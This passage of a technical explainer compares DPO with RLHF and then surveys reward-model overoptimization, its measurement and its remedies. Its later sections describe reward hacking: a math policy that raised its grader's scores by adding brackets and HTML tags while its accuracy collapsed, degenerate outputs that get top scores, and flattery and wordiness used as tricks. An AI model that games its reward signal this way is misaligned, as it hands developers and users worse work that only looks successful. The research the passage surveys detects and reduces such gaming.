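So the update makes the preferred answer more probable relative to the rejected one. As with an ordinary reward model, the update is largest for pairs ranked in the wrong order. When Rafailov and colleagues left out the factor 1 − p, the policy could degenerate.

DPO needs no separate reward model, critic or new answers during training, and experiments by Rafailov and colleagues made the reward model look unnecessary. In their tests on models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO controlled the sentiment of text better than RLHF with PPO did, and it matched or beat RLHF on summaries and single-turn dialogue.

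### When both methods should give the same policy

Swamy and colleagues prove that, under ideal conditions, the two methods arrive at the same policy. Suppose the reward model and the policy's implicit rewards can express exactly the same set of scoring functions. Fitting the reward model finds the scores that make the raters' choices most probable, and reinforcement learning then finds the policy whose implicit rewards equal those scores, apart from the constant for each prompt. DPO also finds the scores in that set that make the choices most probable, but it does so by training the policy directly, so it reaches the same policy in one stage of training.

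The result holds however few comparisons there are and whatever answers they cover. But it assumes that every stage of training finds the true optimum and that the network can represent the resulting policy.

Real networks may not meet these conditions. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song and colleagues, 2025) works out what happens with unlimited data when one or both networks are too limited to meet them.

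| Can the policy network represent the ideal policy? | Can the reward model represent the true reward? | Better method |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Equal |
| No | Yes | RLHF is never worse and sometimes better |
| Yes | No | DPO is never worse and sometimes better |
| No | No | Depends on the case |

When only the policy network is too limited, RLHF recovers the true reward and then finds the best policy the network can represent. DPO may end up with a worse policy, because it looks for the available policy that best predicts raters' choices, which may not be the one with the highest reward. When only the reward model is too limited, RLHF loses information that DPO would have used. This could happen when a developer uses a small reward model for a large policy, as OpenAI did for InstructGPT.

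Developers have limited data, so the number of comparisons each method needs also matters. Shi and colleagues construct a task in which answers have d measurable features but the reward depends on only k of them. With n comparisons, DPO's error is at least proportional to d/n, while a reward model limited to a few features has an error of about k log(d)/n. If 10 features out of 10,000 matter, k log(d) is about 92, so DPO would need roughly a hundred times as many comparisons for the same error, ignoring constant factors.

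Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) object in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* that this result depends on an unusual kind of reward model and on a fitting method tailored to the true reward. The construction proves that a reward model can reduce the amount of data required, but experiments are needed to show whether it does so for language models.

### An experiment on Reddit summaries

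Swamy and colleagues compared the two methods on the Reddit summarization task, using Pythia, a family of small open models. They tried to keep everything the same except the reward model. Both methods started from the same supervised policy and used the same comparisons, and the reward model also started from that policy's network.

Both methods even used the same loss, DPO's, so they differed only in the pairs of summaries they trained on. The direct method used the original comparisons. For the other method, the policy wrote 25 summaries of each post, the reward model ranked them, and the highest and lowest became the preferred and rejected answers. This second method is online DPO, which stands in for reinforcement learning here. Because neither method used PPO, a difference in their results can't be explained by PPO being a better training algorithm than DPO.

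GPT-4o, the OpenAI model that served as judge, preferred the summaries from online DPO. Online DPO's win rate stayed about 10 to 12 percentage points above that of ordinary DPO when the researchers varied the number of comparisons. Both methods made the same number of updates, so extra training does not explain the difference. A poorly tuned baseline does not explain it either, because the researchers tuned ordinary DPO until it scored well above the results in earlier papers.

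They also ran online DPO on a policy that had already finished ordinary DPO, and the policy improved further. The reward model had trained on exactly the same comparisons as the policy, so it had evidently learned something from them that the policy had not. The improvement also appeared when the researchers calculated the training objective instead of using GPT-4o's judgments, so online DPO had probably not just learned to exploit GPT-4o's preferences.

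### Explanations that the experiments weaken

Training the policy on its own answers may help because those are the answers it needs to improve. Swamy and colleagues reply that the labels on these answers come from a reward model trained on the old comparisons, so they contain no new information about what people want. This argument shows that fresh answers are unnecessary in principle, but they may still help a real network with a limited training budget.

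Other researchers have suggested that DPO fails to keep the policy close enough to the reference policy. Comparisons cover few of the possible answers, and DPO does not directly control the probabilities of the rest. Swamy and colleagues accept that this contributes, but point out that in earlier studies, adding a KL penalty to DPO did not close the whole gap. In their own experiment, both methods used the same form of regularization.

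Extra training pairs might also make the optimization easier, even if they are redundant. Swamy and colleagues compare this to filling in more squares of a Sudoku, which makes the puzzle easier even though the original squares already determined the answer. They tested the idea by having the policy write summaries of additional posts and labeling them with the reward model. This nearly tripled the training data but barely changed the win rate.

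Reward models might make better use of varied data. The Reddit comparisons include summaries from many different policies, so the researchers tested this idea on a narrower dataset, in which the supervised policy wrote every summary and GPT-4o chose the winners. Online DPO still improved a policy that had finished ordinary DPO. But when both methods started from the supervised policy, they did about equally well.

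Swamy and colleagues find that tie unsurprising, because in that case online DPO only replaced GPT-4o's labels with the reward model's on the same kind of summary. The tie suggests that a reward model is most useful for judging answers that the original comparisons did not cover, which restores some support for the idea that fresh answers matter.

The last of these explanations, that reward models generalize better to unfamiliar answers, seems to be true. Of three ways of scoring summaries, an ordinary reward model predicted held-out comparisons best, a policy's log probabilities came second, and DPO's implicit rewards came last. The order was the same when the three methods chose the best of N new summaries. However, the difference already existed on familiar kinds of data, so better generalization to unfamiliar answers cannot be the root cause. Something must make a reward model easier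 to learn.

### A simple judge and a complicated writer

Swamy and colleagues propose that judging summaries is simpler than writing them, so a network can learn to judge them from fewer comparisons than it needs to learn to write them. In their maze illustration, a few examples can show that the best routes are those that reach the exit without crossing a wall, which is enough to judge any route. A policy needs examples covering every point in the maze, because it has to learn which way to turn at each one.

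RLHF first learns a simple reward model and then searches for a policy that scores well under it, which restricts the search to policies that are optimal for some simple reward. DPO searches among all policies. Many of these fit the comparisons but are not optimal for any simple reward, and a limited set of comparisons may not be enough to rule them out.

Swamy and colleagues argue that a reward model can be easier to learn than a policy, even though a policy and its implicit rewards contain the same information. Getting the implicit rewards from a policy takes only a logarithm, but getting the ideal policy from a reward requires reinforcement learning. An implicit reward also has to be a sum of token scores, each of which reflects everything that could follow that token. DPO therefore has to learn the more complicated of the two, the policy, even though its loss looks like a reward model's.

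The hypothesis also requires that networks learn simple functions from less data than complicated ones, even when they are large enough to represent both. Swamy and colleagues cite several theories of why this happens, but their argument does not depend on any one of them. As evidence that judging summaries is simple, they report that a reward model much smaller than the policy selected summaries about as well as one the same size as the policy, and that a much larger one did no better.

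If the hypothesis is correct, the reward model's advantage should disappear when writing is as simple as judging. Swamy and colleagues tested this by creating that situation in two ways.

The first experiment limited summaries to two words to make them easier to write. GPT-4o wrote the pairs of summaries and chose the better one in each pair. A round of online DPO on a policy already trained with ordinary DPO raised the win rate by at most about one percentage point.

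They then made judging harder by changing the reward to ROUGE-L, a word-overlap metric that takes word order into account. To predict this reward perfectly, a judge would have to store the human-written summary of every post, and it could then write a perfect answer by copying that summary. Online DPO brought no improvement. Another pass of ordinary DPO raised the policy's score slightly, so the policy had not reached its limit.

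These are the strongest results in favor of the hypothesis, though both have other possible explanations. When summaries are only two words long, one policy can't do much better than another. With ROUGE-L, the reward model never sees the human-written summary, so it may have been too inaccurate to help. The figures also aren't directly comparable with the gap of 10 to 12 points, because that gap is between two policies trained from the same starting point, while the two later tests measure what a further round adds after DPO.

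Varying the number of comparisons was also inconclusive. With enough data, DPO should learn to write as well as RLHF does, so the gap between them should eventually vanish. The gap stayed roughly constant up to the full dataset, which Swamy and colleagues interpret as a sign that far more comparisons would be needed. That is possible, but several other explanations would also predict a constant gap.

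The evidence comes mainly from one task and from small models, with GPT-4o rather than people judging the results. Swamy and colleagues say only that they found less evidence against this hypothesis than against the others. They expect a larger gap on tasks that require longer planning, such as extended conversations, but did not test this.

### Learning to judge without learning to write

Razin and colleagues challenge part of this account in a separate study from their work on reward variance. They prove that an implicit reward model can judge answers that its policy cannot write. It should be unable to do this if it is inaccurate because it has to learn to write as well as judge.

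An implicit reward depends on how much an answer's probability has changed, not on how large it is. Suppose that a policy has a one in a billion chance of writing a correct answer to a hard problem. That chance needs to grow by at most a factor of e⁵, or about 148, for the implicit reward of every correct answer to exceed that of every wrong one by 0.5 at β = 0.1. The implicit rewards then separate correct answers from wrong ones perfectly, but the policy still has only about a one in 7 million chance of writing a correct answer.

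Razin and colleagues confirmed this with a puzzle in which the answer is a Hamiltonian cycle, a route through a network of points that visits each point once and returns to the start. Computer scientists believe that finding such a route is much harder than checking one. The researchers trained a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model on pairs of routes, one correct and one incorrect. Its implicit rewards identified the correct route in 99.3% of new pairs, compared with 98.0% for an ordinary reward model, but the Pythia model generated no correct routes.

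Implicit reward models usually do worse, which Razin and colleagues attribute to their dependence on particular words. An ordinary reward model computes its score from the network's internal representation of the whole answer, and answers with similar meanings tend to have similar representations. An implicit reward adds up changes in the probabilities of specific tokens. The probabilities at each position must sum to 1, so making "excellent" more probable takes probability away from "superb". Training on one good answer can therefore lower the implicit reward of another that means the same thing.

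This can be severe. In one experiment, researchers trained both kinds of reward model to prefer four short sentences agreeing with a statement over four disagreeing with it. Both were perfect on those sentences. On paraphrases of them, the ordinary reward models still chose correctly every time, while the implicit ones did so only about 2% of the time.

The results were less one-sided with more realistic data. The next table gives accuracy averaged over six language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters.

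| Training data | Test data | Ordinary reward model | Implicit reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| General chat | Same kind of data | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| General chat | Paraphrased or translated answers | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| General chat | Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| Mathematics | Same kind of data | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| Mathematics | Mathematics from another benchmark | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| Mathematics | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

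The ordinary reward models did better than the implicit ones when the wording changed but the subject did not. When the subject changed, the implicit models did as well or better, and the researchers do not explain why. They did rule out two other differences between the models as causes: the implicit rewards' use of the reference policy and their dependence on the network's representations of unfinished answers.

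Swamy and colleagues took the lower accuracy of implicit rewards as evidence that DPO has to learn the harder task of writing. Razin and colleagues weaken that evidence by showing that a policy can learn to judge responses without learning to write them. The lower accuracy therefore needs another explanation, and one is that implicit rewards rely on particular words.

The broader claim still stands, because a developer wants a policy that writes good answers and the Hamiltonian-cycle policy wrote none, despite its nearly perfect judgment. Razin and colleagues accept that a difference in difficulty between judging and writing may explain why RLHF produces better policies than DPO, and they suggest that DPO's dependence on particular words could be a second cause.

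Swamy and colleagues' two tests do not clearly separate these causes. The ROUGE-L result fits both, because a metric that counts shared words gives no advantage to a reward model that depends less on wording. The two-word result fits the simple-judge hypothesis better. Implicit rewards can fail on very short answers too, and Razin and colleagues prove that, in a simplified setting, they do no better than guessing on one-token answers not seen in training. Running both tests with larger models and human judges would help, as would measuring each trained policy's sensitivity to paraphrase.

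### Measuring the gap within one model

Before DPO existed, researchers at OpenAI had measured how well a language model judges its own answers. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022), they fine-tuned models to answer a question, say whether an answer has flaws, and write a critique describing a flaw. Each model learned all three tasks together, so it had the same knowledge for each. The paper credits Alex Gray with the name "generator-discriminator gap".

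Comparing these abilities requires a common scale. Saunders and colleagues used the quality of the answers that each ability could deliver:

- **Generating:** the average quality of one answer.
- **Discriminating:** the quality of the better of two answers, as chosen by the model's own estimate of whether each has a flaw.
- **Critiquing:** the quality of the better of two answers, as chosen by how severe a flaw the model's critique identified. People or a program checked each critique first.

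If a model gets better answers by choosing among candidates than by generating one, it can recognize quality that it does not reliably produce. Having it choose between answers to the same question tests this better than measuring how accurately it judges answers across different questions, because a model could score well on the second measure just by recognizing which questions are hard.

The main task was to summarize one aspect of a text, such as a story's setting. The other tasks were adding six-digit numbers, putting words in alphabetical order, answering reading-comprehension questions and solving 3-SAT logic puzzles, in which many short conditions must all be satisfied. Discriminating and critiquing both gave better answers than generating, except when a model could not do the task at all.

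Discriminating worked better than critiquing on summaries and logic puzzles, so the model's yes-or-no judgments there reflected flaws that its critiques failed to describe. Critiquing worked better on addition and reading comprehension. As models became more capable, the gap on summaries stayed about the same, and there was no consistent trend across all the tasks.

The comparison slightly favors critiquing, because people or programs reject invalid critiques and the model gets no such help when discriminating. On summaries, the discriminator may have had an unfair advantage too. Saunders and colleagues suggest that it could recognize particular writers' styles and learn whose summaries tended to have flaws.

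The results on summaries also depend on human judgments, which missed many flaws. Raters found something to criticize in 54% of model-written summaries without help, and in 78% when they could see the model's critiques. In another test, people wrote summaries with a deliberately hidden flaw, which other raters found 27% of the time alone and 45% of the time with the model's help. Later methods of training on written judgments and rubrics try to use models' ability to point out flaws.

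Saunders and colleagues warn that judging is not always easier than answering. To judge a plan to deal with climate change, for example, a rater may need answers to economic questions that are just as hard. Their models were trained only by imitation, so the results do not show whether the gap would remain after reinforcement learning.

More recent work shows that judging can also be the weaker ability. Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues (2026), in *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers*, had a 70-billion-parameter Llama model write many answers to each question and used other models to pick one. Often the judges chose a wrong answer even though a correct one was among them. They call this shortfall the generation-verification gap. Saunders and colleagues measured nearly the opposite, a case where the judge can find better answers than the policy usually writes.

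A judge can improve a policy's accuracy and still overlook correct answers that the policy generated. Suppose that a policy answers 60% of questions correctly on the first attempt, that at least one of its 100 attempts is correct for 95% of questions, and that a judge picks a correct attempt for 80% of questions. The judge adds 20 points to the policy's first-attempt accuracy, and a perfect judge would add another 15.

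Saad-Falcon and colleagues recovered part of what their judges missed by combining 33 reward models and language-model judges, whose success rates differed by up to 37.5 points. Weighting the judges by accuracy worked up to 11.2 points better than a simple average when the researchers had plenty of correct answers to set the weights. Their method needs very few correct answers because it estimates the weights mainly from how the judges agree and disagree. It reached an average accuracy of 87.7% and improved on the policy's first answers by 14.5% on average. However, these questions all had checkable answers. Judges that agree about a joke or a poem may only share a taste, and researchers have no answer key to test for that.

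### How training narrows the gap

Reinforcement learning trains the policy to write the answers that the reward model already scores highly. In the three-answer example, ideal training at β = 0.5 raises the probability of C, the highest-scoring answer, from 20% to 80%.

The gain depends on the reward model being right. If it had swapped the scores of B and C, the same training would have led the policy to write B 89% of the time, and the true average reward would have risen from 0.70 to only 1.05, instead of 1.76. Training on the swapped scores cannot teach the policy to prefer C, however good its other abilities are, because those scores rank B above C.

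A simple model shows how the size of the gain depends on the judge's accuracy. Suppose that the scores and the true quality of a policy's answers both follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. Measure each in standard deviations from its average, and let ρ be the correlation between them. Quality can then be written as

quality = ρ × score + remainder

where the remainder is independent of the score and averages 0. The reward model chooses the answer with the highest score and takes no account of the remainder, which therefore still averages 0 among the chosen answers. As Reddy M and Karmakar (2026) prove in *Proof-Carrying Cognition*, this gives

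expected gain in quality = ρ × expected highest score among N answers

The highest of five draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.16 standard deviations above the mean. If the correlation between a judge's scores and actual quality is 0.5, the answer it scores highest out of five is therefore on average 0.5 × 1.16, or about 0.58, standard deviations better than an ordinary answer. With a perfect judge, the gain would be 1.16.

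| Answers to choose from | Gain with a perfect judge | Gain with a correlation of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.28 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 0.58 |
| 16 | 1.77 | 0.88 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.25 |

A gain of 0.58 moves the average answer to about the 72nd percentile of the policy's earlier answers, and a gain of 1.16 moves it to about the 88th. The weaker judge would have to choose among about 60 answers to match a perfect judge choosing among five.

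Reinforcement learning converts higher scores into higher quality at the same rate. The ideal solution multiplies each answer's probability by exp(score/β), which moves a normal distribution of scores up by 1/β without changing its width. Average quality rises by ρ/β. With β = 0.86 and a correlation of ρ = 0.5, scores rise by 1.16 and quality by 0.58. A single answer from the trained policy is, on average, as good as the highest-scoring of five from the original policy.

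Real scores do not follow the formula closely. In an experiment by Reddy M and Karmakar on writing small programs, a judge whose scores had a correlation of about 0.50 with true quality achieved only 0.32 of a perfect judge's value when choosing among 4,096 candidates. Language models judging real code did much better than expected. Their correlation was only about 0.12, but they achieved 0.74 of a perfect judge's value when choosing among 32 candidates, because they were good at recognizing the best answers even though their scores tracked quality poorly overall. In both cases the researchers could measure true quality by running the programs, but there is no equivalent test for jokes.

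The formula also assumes that the relationship between score and quality stays the same among the highest-scoring answers. Under that assumption, a weak judge slows progress but never reverses it. The assumption can fail for a learned reward model, because its highest scores may go to answers it overrates.

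## How far to optimize before quality falls

Training a policy against a reward model usually improves the policy's answers at first. If training continues long enough, the answers get worse while the reward model's score keeps rising. Researchers call this overoptimization. It is an instance of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being good when it becomes a target. Developers need to know when to stop, and whether more comparisons or a better method would let them train longer.

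### Why bad answers can get the highest scores

In the simple model with normally distributed scores and quality, a reward model's errors slow the improvement in quality but never reverse it. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) reach the same conclusion in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* for normally distributed errors that are independent of quality. For quality to fall, the errors must follow some other pattern, such as being especially large among the highest-scoring answers.

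Quality can fall when training produces answers unlike those that raters compared. If longer answers were always better in the comparisons, the reward model may keep rewarding length even after extra words stop helping. Gao and colleagues saw this in other experiments with InstructGPT's prompts, where optimized policies wrote very long answers even when a short one would have been better.

In the ideal solution to the training objective, a rare error can suddenly become the most common output as the KL penalty weakens. Suppose that the reference policy has a one in a billion chance of writing a particular nonsense answer, and that the reward model scores it 10 points above every other answer. Ideal training multiplies its probability relative to the others by exp(10/β), where β is the strength of the KL penalty. With β = 1, the policy writes the nonsense about 0.002% of the time. With β =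 0.5 it does so 33% of the time, and with β = 0.4, 99% of the time. Real training cannot jump to an answer this rare, because the policy would almost never write it. It has to get there through other answers with progressively higher scores.

In *Deep Dive into LLMs like ChatGPT*, Karpathy describes a collapse of this kind. The pelican jokes improve for the first few hundred updates, then suddenly get much worse. By about 1,000 updates, the top joke is "the the the the the", which the reward model gives a perfect score of 1.0. He presents this as typical of long training, but the joke is an illustration, and he does not cite a run that produced it.

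Inputs that get absurdly high scores are called adversarial examples. A developer could label the repeated word as a terrible joke and retrain the reward model, but Karpathy argues that this never solves the problem, because a large network has a practically infinite number of other adversarial examples. However, correcting one example may also lower the scores of similar ones, so his argument does not settle whether developers can remove errors faster than new ones appear during training.

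Documented cases are less clear-cut than the repeated-word example. Gao and colleagues had a small reward model choose among answers to the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" A much larger reward model supplied the gold reward.

| Answers to choose from | Answer chosen | Small model's score | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 100 | A description of a tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
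| 3,000 | A description of a bore hole | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | A description of a pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

The small model picked the right answer out of ten, but when it had more to choose from, it scored some wrong answers higher. The gold reward was also imperfect, since it scored the pothole slightly above the sponge.

In a more severe case, Ackermann and colleagues trained small policies on school mathematics problems and used a language model to grade the answers. The grader was given the correct solution, yet one policy learned to raise its grades by adding excessive brackets and new HTML tags. A larger policy, with 1.5 billion parameters, solved 37.5% of test problems before training and 1.9% afterwards.

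### The experiment with a gold reward model

Researchers had often observed overoptimization but seldom measured it, because doing so requires a great many human comparisons. Gao and colleagues used InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model in place of human labelers and treated its score as the gold reward. It labeled 100,000 pairs of answers, marking the higher-scoring answer in each pair as preferred. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these comparisons. They then optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each smaller model, using best-of-N or PPO, and tracked the gold reward.

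The gold reward rose and then fell. Two formulas fit its course:

best-of-N: R(d) = d × (α − γd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d × (α − γ log d)

R is the average gold reward, scaled so that the starting policy scores 0 and one unit is a standard deviation. The distance d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. α and γ are constants fitted separately for each method and reward model. (The paper's symbol for γ is β, which here stands for the KL penalty.) Roughly, α measures how fast quality improves at first, and γ measures how fast the reward model's errors offset that improvement.

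The peak is where the slope of R is zero. For best-of-N, the slope is α − 2γd, so

d* = α / 2γ and R(d*) = α² / 4γ

For reinforcement learning, the slope is α − γ log d − γ, so

d* = exp(α/γ − 1) and R(d*) = γ × d*

The paper gives the fitted constants only in graphs, so the next table uses made-up values. In the table, α is 1 for best-of-N and 0.6 for reinforcement learning, and γ is 0.2 for both.

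| KL divergence (nats) | d | Gold reward, best-of-N | Gold reward, reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 2 | 1.20 | 0.92 |
| 6.25 | 2.5 | **1.25** | 1.04 |
| 9 | 3 | 1.20 | 1.14 |
| 25 | 5 | 0 | 1.39 |
| 54.6 | 7.39 | | **1.48** |
| 100 | 10 | | 1.39 |
| 400 | 20 | | 0.02 |

Best-of-N peaks at 6.25 nats, which corresponds to choosing among about 1,400 answers. Choosing among 16 already gives a gold reward of 0.99, or 79% of the maximum. Reinforcement learning peaks much later, at 54.6 nats. Both curves are flat near the top, so a developer who stops somewhat early or late loses little. In this example, stopping reinforcement learning at either 25 or 100 nats lowers the gold reward by only 0.09.

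Gao and colleagues also found that reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-N to reach the same gold reward, but its peak gold reward was higher. KL divergence is therefore a poor way to compare how hard two methods have optimized.

The researchers chose the best-of-N formula using data up to N = 1,000 (about 6 nats), and it then correctly predicted results up to N = 60,000 (about 10 nats). The formula for reinforcement learning has an infinite slope at d = 0, so it probably fails very early in training.

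With larger reward models, the policy could be optimized further before gold reward fell, and gold reward peaked higher. For reinforcement learning, α hardly depended on the reward model's size, and the improvement came from a smaller γ. More data also helped, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. Using four times as many comparisons helped, but training four times on the same ones did not. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less from optimization than the 1.2-billion-parameter one because it started better, but its gold reward peaked at nearly the same KL divergence.

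Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty made training level off earlier but didn't raise the gold reward at any distance from the starting policy, so its effect was like stopping training early. They warn that this result may depend on their settings. PPO also limits each update, which already slows the policy's movement away from its starting point.

Quality also rises and then falls in methods that leave out the reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement learning curve also fits DPO and similar methods, with GPT-4's judgments in place of the gold reward. A quadratic in d fits about as well, so the rise and fall are better established than the exact formula.

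The use of a gold model also limits the original experiment. The learned reward models had the same architecture as the gold model, so they may have shared some of its errors, and those errors would not show up as a loss of quality. The experiment also leaves out any difference between what raters choose and what people want. Gao and colleagues say their formulas may not hold for policies capable enough to actively manipulate the reward model, though they did not think their own policies could do this.

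### How much more data helps

Gao and colleagues found no simple rule for how the curves change with the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. The best achievable gain is roughly proportional to

√(min(log M, K))

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL budget, the largest KL divergence that the developer allows. When K is the smaller of the two, training further helps. When log M is smaller, only more data does.

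The theory assumes that the quality of every possible answer is an independent draw from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Each answer is relevant to a given prompt with probability p. The developer chooses pairs to compare without knowing the answers' quality or which prompt will come up.

The limit from K follows from an inequality that holds for any positive number t:

gain ≤ K/t + tσ²/2

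The right side is smallest at t = √(2K)/σ, which gives

gain ≤ σ√(2K)

With a budget of 2 nats, for example, average quality can rise by at most two standard deviations, even with a perfect reward model.

The limit from M comes from counting. M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers. Quality is independent from one answer to the next, so the comparisons reveal nothing about any other answer, and choosing one of those gives average quality. The most a developer can hope for is to know the best of the relevant answers that were compared, of which there are on average at most 2pM. The highest of m draws from a normal distribution is at most about σ√(2 log m) above the mean, and Aouad and colleagues obtain

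gain ≤ σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM))

They also show that a developer can come close to these limits. Comparing every pair among about √(2M) answers takes at most M comparisons and ranks them completely. Taking the best relevant answer then gives a gain of about σ√(2 log(p√(2M))). For large M, the logarithm here is about half the one in the upper limit, so the two gains differ by a factor of at most about √2. The gain grows at the same rate when raters make random errors, because each answer appears in many comparisons.

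The useful KL budget grows very slowly with data. Collecting ten times as many comparisons increases it by about 1.2 to 2.3 nats, depending on which of the two expressions is more accurate.

The independence assumption is implausible for reward models. It implies that comparing two pelican jokes gives no information about a third, but the purpose of a reward model is to generalize to new answers. The probability p partly accounts for answers that suit several prompts, but it does not let the reward model learn what makes a joke funny. The theory also predicts that quality levels off rather than falls. Its ideal reward model gives unfamiliar answers an average score, so it never overrates them, whereas real reward models do. The case for the rule therefore rests mainly on how well it fits experiments.

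Aouad and colleagues used a gold reward model with 70 billion parameters and trained reward models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They took 1,000 prompts from a public chatbot-comparison site, generated 600 answers to each with a 4-billion-parameter policy, and split each set of answers into 300 separate pairs. The smallest dataset had 600 comparisons on 2 prompts, and the largest had 300,000 on all 1,000. Only 6.8% of the prompts asked for creative writing.

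The researchers tested each reward model on 128 new prompts with 8,192 answers each. They increased N up to 8,192, or about 8 nats, and recorded the highest average gain in gold reward. They then fitted the formula a + b√(log M) to the peaks of ten reward models trained on different amounts of data.

For the 0.6-billion-parameter reward models, this formula explained 99.2% of the variation in the peaks, compared with 99.0% for a formula using log M, 80.3% for one using √M, and 57.1% for one using M itself. Across all three sizes, the proposed formula explained 97% to 99% when the gold model always preferred the answer it scored higher. When the researchers added random errors that changed about a third of the labels, it explained 95% to 96% for the two smaller sizes.

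This is good evidence that returns diminish sharply, but weaker evidence for the √(log M) form. At 0.6 billion parameters, neither √(log M) nor log M fitted clearly better, and with noisy labels log M fitted slightly better. √(log M) fitted significantly better for the two larger model sizes with noise-free labels.

Increasing the number of comparisons, M, 500-fold from 600 to 300,000 raises √(log M) only from 2.53 to 3.55. Another 500-fold increase, to 150 million, would raise it to 4.34. The gain may not grow in proportion to √(log M), because the fitted formula includes a constant, but each further step requires far more comparisons than the last.

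Aouad and colleagues increased M by adding prompts, always with 300 comparisons each. OpenAI's rankings for InstructGPT gave at most 36 comparisons per prompt, and other ways of spending a labeling budget may scale differently. Aouad and colleagues also did not test human preferences or train a policy. They checked the result with a second method that approximates ideal reinforcement learning, but it only reweighted answers that the starting policy had generated. A trained policy can produce answers that 8,192 samples would almost never include, and the reward model may make its worst errors on those answers.

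### Watching a run and deciding when to stop

To decide when to stop optimizing, a developer has to look at the reward model's score alongside the KL divergence and an independent measure of quality. The best independent measure is a new set of human comparisons, preferably from people who did not provide the reward model's training data.

Both curves from Gao and colleagues depend on the square root of the KL divergence, so it makes sense to space these checks evenly on that scale, for example at 1, 4, 9, 16 and 25 nats. At each check, raters compare the current policy with the best earlier version on the same prompts. With 400 independent comparisons, the standard error of the win rate is about 2.5 percentage points, so a win rate above 55% is fairly good evidence of improvement.

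A simple stopping rule is to end training when two checks in a row show no improvement, then release the best earlier version. Waiting for a second failure guards against an unlucky sample, and the delay does little harm because quality changes slowly near its peak. A language model can judge quality between the human checks. Ackermann and colleagues chose their stopping points by win rate, with a language model as judge.

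Developers should also read the highest-scoring answers. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) lists wordiness, flattery, excessive politeness and formatting as the most common superficial tricks. A sharp change in average length or in the use of headings is therefore worth investigating, even if the reward is rising smoothly. Some of these habits come from the raters, who may like them, so human comparisons will not catch all of them.

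The gradient norm, which measures how steeply the expected reward changes with the policy's weights, can give another warning. In Ackermann and colleagues' mathematics runs, it began to rise when the policy started exploiting the grader. Training already computes the gradient, so this check needs no new judgments, but it could miss a trick that raises the reward gradually.

### New comparisons, ensembles and adversarial training

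The most direct remedy is to compare the policy's current answers and refit the reward model. Gao and colleagues' formula gives an optimistic estimate of the benefit. If training covers the distance d in k equal rounds, with a new reward model for each, the gains add up to

R = d × (α − γ log d + γ log k)

With the constants used earlier, four rounds over a distance of 7.39 would raise the gold reward from 1.48 to 3.53. Gao and colleagues had to assume that α and γ stay the same in every round and that distances add up. New comparisons also don't reduce the ordinary random errors that lower α.

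Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, simulated repeated rounds of RLHF on a 410-million-parameter policy, with a 7-billion-parameter gold model in place of human raters. In each of four rounds, they collected comparisons on 1,000 instructions, trained a new reward model and ran 6,000 steps of PPO. Overoptimization shrank from round to round but remained in the fourth, and for most methods the gains tapered off after three rounds.

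Training each round's reward model on the comparisons from all rounds worked far better than alternatives such as using only the latest ones. Restarting the policy from its supervised version each round was reliable but limited how far it could improve. Policies that carried on from the previous round often could not recover from early overoptimization, so a developer who notices the problem late may have to go back to an older version.

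Another option is to use an ensemble of reward models. If three models give a nonsensical joke scores of 0.9, 0.3 and 0.2, their average is 0.47 and the lowest score is 0.2. Training on the lowest score is more cautious than training on the average, because a bad answer earns a high reward only if every model overrates it. However, models trained on similar data may all make the same mistake. Scoring each answer also requires running every model, although developers can avoid this by averaging the models' weights into a single network.

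The measured benefits of reward model ensembles are modest. Wolf and colleagues note that simple averaging brought limited improvement in an earlier study, and some overoptimization remained in their own experiments however they combined the reward models. According to the title of a paper cited by Aouad and colleagues, ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking". An ensemble can make better use of existing comparisons, but it adds no new information about what people want.

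*Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (Bukharin, Qian and colleagues, 2025) directly tests Karpathy's argument by using reinforcement learning to find poor, unfamiliar answers that a reward model scores highly. This worked reliably even on a reward model with 340 billion parameters. Adding these answers to the reward model's training data made later RLHF more stable and more effective.

*Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) reports similar results for policies with 3 and 8 billion parameters. Policies trained with the hardened reward models tended to stay closer to the reference policy, and a language-model judge preferred their answers. Increasing the strength of adversarial training from medium to high did not significantly change the judge's preferences.

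So adding bad examples helps, and the benefit extends beyond the examples themselves. But neither study shows that a developer can then train indefinitely, and neither refutes Karpathy's claim that the supply of adversarial examples never runs out, although the remaining ones may take longer to find.

### Gradient regularization

Ackermann and colleagues leave the reward model alone and change how the policy trains. They argue that an overrated answer often sits on a narrow peak, where a small change to the answer causes a large drop in score, while real quality tends to change more gradually. Their method, gradient regularization, subtracts a penalty for steep slopes:

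objective = expected reward − strength × (gradient norm)²

To find which way to change the weights, the software calculates the gradient twice, once at the current weights and once slightly further along the slope. In one experiment, this lengthened each update from 60 to 150 milliseconds. Writing the answers took 7.4 seconds, so the extra 90 milliseconds added little to the total time.

For general instructions, Ackermann and colleagues trained policies of three sizes with each method and tuned each method's strength separately. The table shows how often GPT-4.1 Nano, a small OpenAI model, preferred the policy's answers to a fixed set of reference answers.

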